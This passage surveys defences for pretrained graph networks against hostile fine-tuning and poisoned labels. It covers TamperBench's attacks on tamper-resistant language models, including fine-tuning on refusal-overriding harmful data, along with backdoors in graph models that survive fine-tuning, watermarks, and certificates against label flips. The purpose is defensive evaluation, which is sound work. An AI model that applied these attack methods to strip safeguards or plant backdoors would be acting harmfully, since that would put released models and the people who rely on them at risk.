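The theorem concerns defences that slow training by enlarging singular values. It does not cover a model that never learned the harmful material. Of the ten earlier defences, a model pretrained on data with hazardous text filtered out lasted longest at the highest learning rate. A GNN publisher can likewise leave a restricted assay out of pretraining, but that will not stop an attacker who has labels for it.

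### Designing a fair comparison

Defences are hard to compare when each paper tests its own defence with different attacks. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine attacks to 21 language models and ran 40 trials for each pair of attack and model to find good attack settings. For each pair, they kept the most harmful model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can favour broken models, such as a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as very harmful after its accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%.

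Fine-tuning on harmful requests phrased to override refusals was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average harmfulness was 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for low-rank adapters. GNNs have no refusals to override, but the small gap suggests that a tester who tunes ordinary fine-tuning carefully will get an attack almost as strong.

Every model, including five with published defences, reached a harm score of at least 0.74 under some attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model it protected scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, reduced the harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no real difference against deliberate attacks. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that immunization is better suited to preventing accidental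 misuse.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences. Against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82, so testing only the weak attack would have made Booster look far more effective than it was.

### The precedent from altered graphs

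Graph researchers met this problem earlier with a different threat, in which the attacker adds or removes edges but does not change the weights. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost all of their designers had tested them with existing attacks made for an ordinary GCN. The team chose seven defences before running any experiments and designed an attack for each.

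Under the new attacks, the measured robustness of the seven defences fell by about 40% on average, and almost half of them did worse than an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN, one of the seven, simplifies the adjacency matrix to filter out suspicious edges. Its accuracy on Cora ML dropped below 24% after changes to 2% of the edges, because the new attack chose edges that the filter keeps. Finding a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for another defence. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage.

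Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned the defences so that poor settings would not make them look weak. For attacks on the whole test set, they compared the GNNs with an MLP that ignores the edges. Once a GNN on an altered graph is less accurate than the MLP, the user is better off discarding the graph, so robustness beyond that point has no value. A fine-tuning test needs a similar reference point.

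### Analysis: a test protocol for a graph network

For fine-tuning, the natural reference point is a network trained from scratch. An attacker gains nothing from a released model that adapts no better than random weights. SGR ignores this, so a better measure is the share of the attacker's advantage that the defence removes:

$$P=\frac{U_{\text{open}}-U_{\text{imm}}}{U_{\text{open}}-U_{\text{scratch}}}$$

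Suppose an attacker wants to predict a restricted kind of toxicity and reaches an AUC of 0.80 with the unprotected encoder, 0.74 with the immunized one and 0.70 from scratch. SGR is only 7.5, but the defence has removed 60% of the encoder's advantage over training from scratch. Values of $P$ above 1 mean no extra protection, since the attacker would switch to training from scratch. If the unprotected encoder is barely better than random weights, $P$ is too noisy to use, and the encoder gave the attacker little advantage to remove. The tester should also fit a random forest to the molecules, or an MLP to the raw node features, and use the best of these results as $U_{\text{scratch}}$.

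For false labels, the tester should instead pick target nodes or compounds and count how many predictions the attacker can flip while accuracy elsewhere falls by no more than, say, one percentage point. This limit serves the same purpose as the MMLU-Pro limit. Without it, an edit that wrecks the whole network, as happened on ogbn-arxiv, would count as a successful targeted attack. The tester should score broad attacks separately, by the total loss of accuracy.

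The tester then runs the same attacks on the immunized network, the unprotected one and a network with random weights:

| Part of the attack | Settings to cover |
|---|---|
| Labels | 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500, chosen both at random and to do the most damage |
| Length | checkpoints from one step to at least ten times the longest simulated attack |
| Learning rate | from too low to learn anything up to the point where training diverges |
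| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and a second-order method for the head |
| Weights trained | a new head only, the released head only, and the whole network |
| Starting point | the released weights, and the same network with its encoder output rescaled |

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends first varying the learning rate and the number of samples or epochs. For GNNs, the number of labels and the number of steps should be varied separately, because 5,000 steps on 50 molecules mostly repeat the same examples. The range of learning rates must be wide enough for an attack to undo the effect of an encoder that merely shrinks the features. Short attacks should also have their own learning-rate schedules, since an early checkpoint from a long run may fall in the warm-up period and make the defence look better than it is.

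A full grid would be wasteful, so the search uses 40 trials for each combination of six label counts, three choices of trained weights and three networks, which makes 2,160 runs. For each combination, the tester should choose the best settings on validation data and repeat them with 20 fresh sets of labels, which adds 1,080 runs. At one minute per run, the whole test takes 54 hours on one machine. The repeats matter because results on small molecular datasets vary widely. If 40 trials differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.9 AUC points, the best will beat the average by about 8 points.

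Some of the test data must come from graphs that the publisher did not use for immunization. For a node classifier, this means a second graph with the same kinds of features, and for a molecular network, new structural families of compounds and new assays. Reporting results separately for the old and new graphs would show whether the defence hinders fine-tuning for the restricted task in general or only on the examples used to represent it.

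Tests of legitimate adaptation should use the same label counts as the attacks, but a different hyperparameter search. An attacker can try 40 settings, whereas an honest chemist may run the package's default script once. The tester should therefore report accuracy on permitted tasks both with default settings and after tuning. A defence that ruins the default run but can be overcome by raising the learning rate would mostly harm honest users. The training data for permitted tasks should also include some wrong labels.

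The last test is an adaptive attack, in which the tester may add layers, change the loss or replace parts of the network. Half an hour was enough to find a weakness in one graph defence, so a few days spent attacking a new defence is a reasonable minimum before a publisher relies on it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that others could test new defences on them. Researchers could publish sets of hostile labels for the same purpose, but a defence that passed such a test would still need to be tested with an attack designed for it.

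## PreGIP: a watermark in a graph network that survives fine-tuning

Immunization is meant to stop a model from learning something new, but a publisher might also want existing behaviour to last after a stranger fine-tunes the weights. The closest published evidence on whether this is possible for a graph network is *PreGIP* (Dai, Lin and Wang, 2024), which describes training a network to keep a watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour by which an owner can recognise copies of a model. The watermark usually survived when the encoders of pretrained GNNs were fine-tuned for other tasks. However, nobody in those tests was trying to change the watermarked behaviour itself, as an attacker would try to change the predictions that a defender wants to keep.

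### A watermark without labels

The usual way to watermark a classifier is to train it to give a chosen class to some secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it is probably a copy. This method does not work for a pretrained encoder, because the publisher does not know which classes its users will want to predict.

PreGIP uses pairs of very different graphs and trains the encoder to give both graphs in a pair nearly the same vector. Any classifier built on the encoder should then put the two in the same class, whatever the classes are. In these synthetic graphs, an edge joins any two nodes with probability 0.2, and the node features are random numbers with the same mean and spread as those in the pretraining data. One graph in each pair has 15 more nodes than the other. Dai and colleagues used 20 pairs, which the owner keeps secret.

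If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the encoder's vectors for the two graphs in a pair, the watermark loss is

$$L_W(\theta)=\sum_{(a,b)}\Big(\lVert h_a-h_b\rVert^2+\sum_{k\in\{a,b\}}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\max\big(0,\;m-\lVert h_k-h_i\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_Q$ are the vectors of real graphs sampled from the pretraining data. The first term pulls each pair together. The second penalises any real graph whose squared distance from a watermark graph is less than $m$, which was 1 in the experiments. Without it, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every graph the same vector.

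The owner needs only a suspect model's predictions to check it. They submit both graphs of every pair and count how often the predicted classes match. On a protein dataset, Dai and colleagues could barely tell copies from unrelated models with one pair, but five pairs were enough to separate most of them.

Their first theorem gives a condition for a match. Suppose the classifier on top of the encoder is an MLP with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ and a common activation function such as ReLU. Let $s$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits for graph $a$. Graph $b$ gets the same class if

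$$\lVert h_a-h_b\rVert<\frac{s}{2\prod_i\lVert W_i\rVert}$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $W_i$. The classifier can stretch the distance between two vectors by at most the product of these values, so no logit differs by as much as $s/2$ between the two graphs, and the leading class stays in front.

### Making the match survive weight changes

Full fine-tuning alters the encoder, so $h_a$ and $h_b$ may drift apart. Dai and colleagues assume that it moves the encoder's weights by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, because pretrained weights are already a good starting point. They then train against the worst change within that distance:

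$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L_W(\theta+\delta)$$

Here $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each training step works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and take three gradient steps that increase the watermark loss, keeping the total change within $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the watermark loss at each of the three altered sets of weights, and add these gradients up.
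3. Add the gradient of the pretraining loss at the unaltered weights, and update the encoder.

Like SOPHON, PreGIP avoids second derivatives by ignoring how the altered weights depend on the original ones. But SOPHON simulates fine-tuning on particular data. PreGIP instead searches for the most damaging weight change in any direction, so it needs no data from the later fine-tuning task.

The theorem extends to fine-tuned encoders if the two vectors stay close enough under every weight change of length $\epsilon$ or less. Training does not guarantee this, since three gradient steps can miss the worst change. The experiments also allowed only a small change, $\epsilon=2$, which is about 0.0045 per weight if spread evenly across a network of 200,000 weights. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 can move every weight that far in about five steps. The evidence that the watermark survives fine-tuning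 is therefore experimental.

### Results after fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues used three datasets with two classes each: PROTEINS (1,113 proteins, labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes), NCI1 (4,110 compounds screened against lung cancer) and FRANKENSTEIN (4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations). They pretrained a two-layer GNN without labels to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same graph. They then trained classifiers with labels for half the graphs, either keeping the GNN fixed or fine-tuning it.

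The AUC in the table comes from comparing, for each setting, 50 classifiers built on the watermarked encoder with 50 built on independently trained encoders. It is the chance that a watermarked model has a higher matching rate than an independent one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | AUC, encoder fixed | AUC, encoder fine-tuned | Fine-tuned accuracy without watermark | Fine-tuned accuracy with watermark |
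|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 100% | 94.5% | 70.3% | 69.6% |
| NCI1 | 100% | 99.0% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 100% | 89.5% | 61.7% | 61.1% |

The watermark barely reduced accuracy, so PreGIP passes a test of trainability that SOPHON did not include. The test was easier than many real adaptations, though, because even PROTEINS supplied about 550 labelled graphs.

Fine-tuning weakened the watermark more than the AUC shows. On FRANKENSTEIN, the gap between the matching rates of watermarked and independent models was 79.5 percentage points with a fixed encoder and 27.5 after fine-tuning. On NCI1, the gap fell from 60 points to 28.5.

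In a second experiment, which more closely resembles the release of a molecular encoder, Dai and colleagues pretrained on 200,000 molecules from ZINC15 and fine-tuned on six other molecular datasets. The AUC ranged from 80% to 100%, and accuracy stayed within one point of the unwatermarked encoder's. These figures are rougher because they come from only ten watermarked and ten independent models per dataset. On the toxicity dataset Tox21, the two groups' matching rates differed by only 8.1 points, possibly because most of its compounds are non-toxic. A classifier that nearly always predicts "non-toxic" will give matching predictions for almost any pair, watermarked or not.

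Dai and colleagues also trained a version without the search for damaging weight changes. They report that the complete method had a much higher AUC after fine-tuning, but they show this only in a chart. They do give figures for adding random noise to the weights during training, a weaker preparation than searching for the worst change. They tested this with a different watermark, which trains the encoder to treat random graphs as members of one class. The noise raised that watermark's AUC after fine-tuning from 58.5% to 71.4% on PROTEINS and from 52.5% to 59.9% on NCI1, but lowered it from 68.3% to 56.2% on FRANKENSTEIN.

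Long fine-tuning can also remove the watermark, which survived 300 epochs on PROTEINS but could fail after that. The accuracies plotted for 50 to 500 epochs all lie between roughly 67% and 71%, so a thief who removed the watermark this way would lose a few points at most. Dai and colleagues nevertheless consider fine-tuning beyond 300 epochs impractical because the classifier overfits and loses accuracy. They did not vary the learning rate, although changing it was the most damaging single change in the tests of immunized image generators.

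Deliberate attempts to remove the watermark had little success. The AUC stayed above 90% after Dai and colleagues pruned half of the network's weights, and above 85% when they fine-tuned for 100 epochs before pruning. They also simulated a thief who trains a new set of secret pairs into the encoder while fine-tuning it, and the original watermark still had an AUC of 93% on PROTEINS and 99% on NCI1. In all of these tests, the simulated thief did not know which graphs the owner had used.

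### Backdoors can persist too

Like a watermark, a backdoor is an unusual response to special inputs, and two attack papers found that backdoors in graph models can survive fine-tuning. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, the backdoor is in a graph prompt, and the user fine-tunes the classifier on clean labels. The table shows how often inputs with the trigger received the attacker's chosen class.

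| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.3% | 94.2% | 88.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 76.3% | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| After fine-tuning, attack without its fine-tuning-resistant part | 41.0% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

The paper's text gives the loss as under 5%, but its results show a loss of 14 to 16 points. Even so, the resistant part raised the success rate after fine-tuning by 33 to 37 points, a much clearer comparison than the one for PreGIP. The user in this test changed only the classifier, not the prompt or encoder.

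*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on encoders pretrained on graphs from several domains. After the encoder was fine-tuned, the backdoor still worked on 96.0% to 99.3% of inputs with the trigger, a loss of 0.6 to 4.0 points. Unlike PreGIP, the attack leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and exploits behaviour the encoder already has. The fine-tuning was probably mild, since the users had only five labels per class and an earlier attack lost no more than 9.4 points in the same test.

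Someone who downloads a graph model therefore cannot count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, which takes methods designed for the purpose.

### Watermarks in copies trained from predictions

An attacker can also copy a model without taking its protected weights, by sending it inputs and training a new network on its outputs. This is called model extraction. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four graph watermarks against it. PreGIP was not one of them, but the results show how other watermarks perform in tests not run by their designers.

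Some of the watermarks were unreliable even before an attack. On seven homophilic graphs, two had a median verification rate of 100% on the protected model, but the other two had 72% and 22%. On Computers, a network of products that people buy together, all four reached 100% on the protected model, but their rates fell to 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0% in the extracted copies. The copies still matched the model's ordinary behaviour well, with median agreement between 71% and 85%. On RomanEmpire, a heterophilic graph, the watermark that had lasted best on Computers never exceeded 5.9% in the copies, even when Zhao and colleagues allowed more queries or gave the attacker more detailed outputs.

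A copy trained on a model's answers to ordinary inputs may not inherit the watermark, because those answers contain little trace of it. Anyone who has downloaded an encoder can make such a copy on their own computer, with no limit on queries, by training a new encoder to reproduce its vectors for real molecules. PreGIP keeps its watermark graphs away from real ones, so its watermark might well be lost in the copy.

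### Analysis: why the watermark survives

For linear probing, the gradient formula from earlier gives an exact answer. One step on labelled graphs with vectors $h_i$ changes the difference between the logits of a watermark pair by

$$\Delta(z_a-z_b)=-\eta\sum_i\big((h_a-h_b)\cdot h_i\big)(p_i-y_i)$$

If $h_a=h_b$, this is zero for any set of labels, correct or not. Any head then assigns the two graphs the same class.

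When the encoder changes too, the watermark's survival depends on how much training on the new examples affects the encoder's output for the watermark graphs. *WGLE* (2025), which proposes another watermark for GNNs, reports that two versions of it resisted fine-tuning better than a third. It says this is probably because these two versions use a generated graph to trigger the watermark, which separates the watermark from the main task, so training on the main task hardly affects it.

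The six-node graph shows how much this separation matters. The published head is $w=(2,-2)$, and node 1 has smoothed features (1, 0). Its prediction survives any change to $w$ shorter than

$$\frac{|f_1\cdot w|}{\lVert f_1\rVert}=2$$

Someone who trains on node 5, with features (0, 1), changes only the second weight. They can train for a million steps and move the head much further than 2 without changing the prediction for node 1. An attacker who trains on node 1 with a wrong label moves the head along $f_1$, which is the shortest way out of the safe region. After three steps, the head has moved by 2.2 and the prediction has flipped.

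Fine-tuning a model protected by PreGIP involves training on graphs other than the watermark graphs, much as somebody else might train on node 5 and not on node 1. But an attacker can fine-tune a toxicity model on the very compounds it must not misclassify, giving them wrong labels, as when the attacker mislabels node 1.

### Analysis: protecting real predictions the same way

A publisher could replace $L_W$ in PreGIP's objective with a loss on predictions that should never change, such as "toxic" for a list of known poisons. Training would then aim to find weights that keep these predictions the same under any weight change of length up to $\epsilon$.

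In the linear GNN, the easiest way to do this is to make the head larger. With $w=(20,-20)$, every node keeps its class, and the safe distance for node 1 grows from 2 to 20. The attacker now needs 21 steps of size 1, instead of three, to flip node 1. But a learning rate of 10 brings the attack back to three steps, just as a higher rate undid the effect of shrinking the features earlier. A deeper network has other ways to satisfy the objective, but training still considers only changes within $\epsilon$, and an attacker can make larger ones.

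PreGIP's pairing could also be applied to real inputs. If the encoder gives a known poison almost the same vector as several other toxic compounds, an attacker who trains only a new head will struggle to flip the prediction for just one of them, just as no head can separate nodes 1 and 2 in the toy graph. The attacker could still make the predictions for the whole group wrong, but this broader attack would be easier to notice.

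Accuracy on later tasks was also significantly worse when Dai and colleagues built their watermark from random pairs of real graphs instead of synthetic ones. Pairing similar compounds might reduce accuracy less, but the encoder would still become worse at telling them apart, which is the ability MoleculeACE tests.

PreGIP is more useful for tracing a model than for protecting its predictions. If an attacker fine-tunes a released encoder and offers the result as an online service, the publisher could submit the secret pairs and gather evidence of the model's origin. But because the watermark survives fine-tuning, it can't show that a model is unaltered. A model that makes false toxicity predictions can still carry it, so a user who wants to confirm that they have the original release needs a checksum, or a test that fails when the weights change.

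A small experiment would show whether PreGIP's training also resists a deliberate attack. The tester would give an attacker the 20 secret pairs. The attacker would label one graph in each pair as class A and the other as class B, then fine-tune the whole network on these 40 graphs. The tester would repeat the attack on an encoder trained with the watermark but without the search for damaging weight changes, tuning the learning rate separately for each encoder and counting the steps until the pairs separate. If separation takes many more steps with the full PreGIP encoder, the method would be worth trying on real predictions.

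## Certifying predictions when some adaptation labels are hostile

A laboratory that adapts a public GNN with labels from outside contractors controls the training procedure, so it can calculate the worst effect that a given number of wrong labels could have on a prediction. If the prediction would still not change, it is certified against that many wrong labels. The GNN's publisher cannot make this calculation, because whoever downloads the weights will decide how to train them.

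*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, gives the first exact certificate against label poisoning for neural networks. It either proves that a prediction is safe or finds a set of wrong labels that changes it. Earlier methods could fail to certify a safe prediction.

### Choosing labels, then training

Suppose there are two classes, written as $+1$ and $-1$, and the laboratory has $m$ labels $y$. The attacker replaces them with $\tilde y$, which may differ from $y$ in at most $r$ places. The laboratory then trains on $\tilde y$ without knowing which labels are false. Let $\hat p_t$ be the score of test node $t$ after training on the true labels and $p_t$ its score after training on the altered ones. The attacker's problem is

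$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\,p_t\quad\text{where } p_t \text{ comes from training on } \tilde y \text{ and } \lVert\tilde y-y\rVert_0\le r$$

If the minimum is above zero, no allowed set of label flips changes the predicted class. This minimum is hard to compute because every candidate set of labels requires a complete training run, which places one optimisation problem inside another.

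This is a certificate for a single node. A collective certificate covers a whole test set and gives the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change. The two can differ greatly, because single-node certificates allow different flips for each node, whereas a real attacker poisons the training data once.

The laboratory sees only the labels it receives, some of which may be false. The certificate still holds because the true labels are within $r$ flips of the received ones. If no set of up to $r$ flips changes the prediction, training on the true labels would have given the same prediction, though it may still be wrong.

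### Replacing the network with a kernel

The neural tangent kernel makes the inner problem manageable. If the layers are infinitely wide and the initial weights are drawn from a suitable normal distribution, the kernel stays fixed during training, and its value $Q_{ij}$ for any two nodes follows from the graph, the features and the architecture.

Sabanayagam and colleagues use the soft-margin loss, which is $\max(0,\,1-y_ip_i)$ for each labelled node, and add a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Training a very wide network with this loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, with $Q$ as its kernel. The SVM scores a node by a weighted vote of the labelled nodes:

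$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\alpha_iQ_{ti}$$

The weights $\alpha$ solve a convex problem:

$$\min_{0\le\alpha_i\le C}\ -\sum_i\alpha_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij}$$

The constant $C$ caps the weight of any one label.

The six-node graph from earlier shows how the two kinds of certificate differ. The linear GNN needs no assumption about width, since its kernel is just $f_i\cdot f_j$. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 have label A ($+1$), nodes 5 and 6 have label B ($-1$), and nodes 3 and 4 are the test set. With $C=1$, flipping one label has these effects:

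| Flipped label | Head | Score of node 3 (class A) | Score of node 4 (class B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Node 1 or 2 | (0, −1) | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Node 5 or 6 | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Neither node gets a single-node certificate, because each node's prediction changes under some label flip. But no single flip changes both predictions, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one of them stays the same whichever label is flipped.

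### The integer program

Checking every possible set of flips takes too long when there are many labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead turn the two-level problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear and some variables must be 0 or 1. Standard solvers can handle such programs. The conversion has three steps:

1. Replace the inner training problem with its optimality conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold exactly when $\alpha$ is a solution. This is valid because the SVM's problem is convex.
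2. Remove the products of labels and weights. The product $z_i=\alpha_i\tilde y_i$ becomes a new variable that must lie between $-\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i$. Two more constraints tie it to the label: $\alpha_i-z_i$ may be at most $C(1-\tilde y_i)$, and $\alpha_i+z_i$ at most $C(1+\tilde y_i)$. When $\tilde y_i=1$, these force $z_i=\alpha_i$, and when $\tilde y_i=-1$, they force $z_i=-\alpha_i$. Products of two labels and a weight get the same treatment.
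3. Replace each "either this is zero or that is zero" condition with a 0-or-1 variable that selects one of the two.

None of these steps is an approximation, so the certificate is exact for the SVM. The program has $3m$ binary variables for a single node, and the collective version adds one more for each test node.

### Results on small graphs

The experiments cover two-class versions of several real graphs, such as Cora-ML and Citeseer, and synthetic graphs of 200 nodes. The two-class Cora-ML graph has 1,245 nodes, and the GNN trains on ten labels per class, so one flip changes 5% of the labels. The table gives the certified ratio for Cora-ML, which is the percentage of test predictions that the collective certificate guarantees, whether or not they are correct. APPNP is a GNN that spreads its predictions over the graph by a method related to PageRank, and SGC is the linear GNN.

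| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| MLP (no edges) | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

These figures are averages over five random seeds, each with 50 test nodes, and the GCN's result for two flips has a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Small differences between the GNNs therefore mean little, and the ranking also changed between datasets. On average, SGC ranked above the ordinary GCN on the two-class Cora-ML and Citeseer graphs and on one of the synthetic graphs. Adding layers generally reduced the certified ratio.

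The results for single-node certificates are worse. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and certified. With one flip on the same graph, it was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the MLP. With four flips, none of the networks had any certified predictions.

The full Citeseer network, with six classes and 120 labels, was even more fragile. One flipped label reduced the GCN's certified accuracy from 66.0% to 10.7%, and two reduced it to zero. SGC's fell from 65.3% to 35.3% with one flip and to 9.3% with two.

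Using the edges helped against a small number of label flips, whereas in the editing experiments a GCN lost more accuracy than an MLP. This may be because the editing experiments used only one contradicting label for training, while here the correct labels stay in the training set and message passing spreads their influence too. Certified ratios were also higher on synthetic graphs with more edges or stronger homophily, except when the attacker could flip many labels.

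On two-class Cora-ML, the certified ratio hardly falls as the number of flipped labels rises from three to six. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not determine the cause. A few flips may be enough to push nearly every node into one class, leaving the nodes that truly belong there correctly classified. The attacker would then need many more flips to change those nodes.

### Running time

A single-node certificate took seconds to minutes on the two-class graphs. The collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average on two-class Cora-ML, with a few runs lasting up to three days. On Citeseer with six classes, where the program has 2,165 binary variables, the exact method took one to 30 minutes per node. The exact method was too slow for the full Cora-ML graph, which has seven classes. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node on that graph, and its results on Citeseer were within a point of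 the exact ones.

For very few labels, trying every set of flips may be quicker. Once a kernel has replaced the network, this seems feasible beyond the one or two flips that Sabanayagam and colleagues give as the limit. Twenty binary labels with up to three flips give only 1,351 label sets, and a computer can fit that many small SVMs in seconds. But 120 labels with six classes and six flips give about 57 trillion.

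*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that its certificate for label flips scales to ogbn-arxiv, a much larger graph than those in earlier work. It also certifies predictions against changes to the graph's edges, which the SVM method does not cover.

### Does the proof cover a pretrained network?

The proof assumes that training starts from random weights, so it does not cover full fine-tuning from pretrained ones. It also assumes very wide layers. For a network of finite width $w$, the gap between its output and the SVM's shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The constant in this bound is unknown, so it is unclear whether a molecular encoder with a few hundred units per layer is wide enough. Computing the kernel from the pretrained weights and running the same program would give an estimate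 rather than a proof.

In linear probing, the encoder is frozen and only a linear head is trained. If the head is trained to its optimum with the soft-margin loss, a weight penalty and no bias term, it is exactly an SVM with kernel $h_i\cdot h_j$, where $h_i$ is the encoder's output for input $i$. The integer program is valid for an SVM with any kernel, so it gives an exact certificate for this head without any assumption about width or random weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested a linear kernel on raw node features but not on the output of a pretrained encoder. With 50 labelled molecules and two classes, the program would have 150 binary variables, compared with 60 for the two-class Cora-ML graph.

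A laboratory relying on this certificate must obtain the encoder from a source it trusts. If the encoder contains a backdoor, the certificate shows only that the contractors' labels cannot change the prediction. The laboratory must also fix $C$ in advance or choose it using trusted labels. The program treats $C$ as a constant, so the certificate does not account for false labels influencing the choice of $C$ if the laboratory tunes it on the contractors' labels.

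A looser kind of certificate can cover full fine-tuning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes how to bound all the weights that training could reach when a limited number of examples are hostile. If every set of weights within the bounds gives the same prediction, that prediction is safe. The method works with ordinary optimisers such as Adam. However, the bounds may include weights that no real attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify some predictions that are safe.

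*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the fine-tuning of an image classifier for retinal scans. The classifier was pretrained without the rarest of four classes. Fine-tuning then introduced that class while an attacker could poison up to 10% of each batch. The guaranteed accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. No comparable result seems to exist for a pretrained GNN.

### Analysis: limiting each supplier

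The laboratory usually knows who supplied each label, which makes certification easier. Suppose five contractors each supply ten of 50 two-class labels, and at most one contractor is dishonest. A dishonest contractor can return $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ wrong versions of their ten labels. The laboratory can check all five contractors with 5,116 training runs, including one on the labels as received. If a prediction is the same in every run, no contractor acting alone could have changed it.

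By comparison, if up to ten false labels could be anywhere among the 50, there would be more than ten billion possible label sets, too many to try. The laboratory can therefore obtain a certificate by trying every case only because it knows the source of each label.

This check requires no assumption about the network, so it also covers full fine-tuning of a pretrained encoder. The laboratory needs to fix the random seed and repeat any hyperparameter tuning within each run. At one minute per run, the check takes 85 hours on one machine, but with a linear head on a frozen encoder it takes minutes at most.

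Another option is partition aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. If each contractor's labels train one model, a dishonest contractor controls only one vote. If all five models agree on a prediction, two dishonest contractors cannot change it, because they can only reduce the vote to 3–2. This needs only five training runs, but each model learns from ten labels and may be inaccurate. Such votes usually give incomplete certificates. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses exact certification.

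### CoLAT: resistance without proof

CoLAT, the defence that relabels suspicious nodes during training, can preserve useful accuracy when many labels are wrong, but it offers no guarantee. Bissessur and colleagues tested it on three label-flipping attacks: NTK, SMulti and LafAK, an older attack that replaces the GNN with a linear approximation. The table shows a GCN's test accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, without a defence and with CoLAT.

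| Dataset | NTK | SMulti | LafAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 46.3% → 53.4% | 35.6% → 67.4% | 52.0% → 62.2% |
| Citeseer | 33.2% → 42.9% | 41.0% → 59.4% | 36.2% → 57.5% |
| PubMed | 35.2% → 76.4% | 49.9% → 71.1% | 48.3% → 71.4% |

On clean labels, CoLAT was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on all three datasets. It also adds little computation. Training on a co-authorship network of 34,000 researchers took 7.7 seconds instead of 4.2.

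The improvement from CoLAT varied widely. On that co-authorship network, flipping 20% of the labels with NTK reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 50.0%, and CoLAT raised it only to 52.8%. On ogbn-arxiv with 30% of labels flipped, CoLAT raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.8% under NTK but only from 20.7% to 24.9% under SMulti.

Correcting false labels explains only part of these gains. In one run on Cora ML, CoLAT restored none of the poisoned labels, yet accuracy rose by ten points. Bissessur and colleagues attribute this to the extra wrong labels that CoLAT introduces, which make the network less sensitive to any particular label.

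These accuracies are much higher than the certified ones for Citeseer, which reached zero at two flips in 120 labels. A certificate counts a node as unsafe if any allowed set of flips could change its prediction, whereas an attack experiment measures only the damage from the flips that one algorithm found.

No one has yet designed an attack specifically against CoLAT. Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how it selects nodes might do more damage. For example, the attacker could give the same false label to a group of linked nodes, so that each node's label matches its neighbours' labels. CoLAT's effect on a pretrained encoder is also unknown.

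### Frozen encoders

If the encoder is frozen, false labels can corrupt only the head, which the laboratory can replace in minutes. Two recent defences train prompts on frozen GNN encoders to address altered graphs, but neither was tested with false labels.

*GPromptShield* tries to identify nodes that an attacker may have affected. It looks for nodes with few neighbours, nodes whose features differ from their neighbours', and nodes on edges that a separate detector flags. It gives each group its own prompt. A second version trains an MLP on the labelled nodes without using the edges, then adds the MLP's most confident predictions to the training labels.

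With five labels per class on Cora, an attack that altered 25% of the edges reduced the accuracy of an ordinary graph prompt from 66.7% to 38.8%. The first version of GPromptShield scored 62.5% with or without the attack, and the second fell only from 68.9% to 68.3%. The tests also included "adaptive" attacks, but these used altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had made to defeat four other defences, not GPromptShield.

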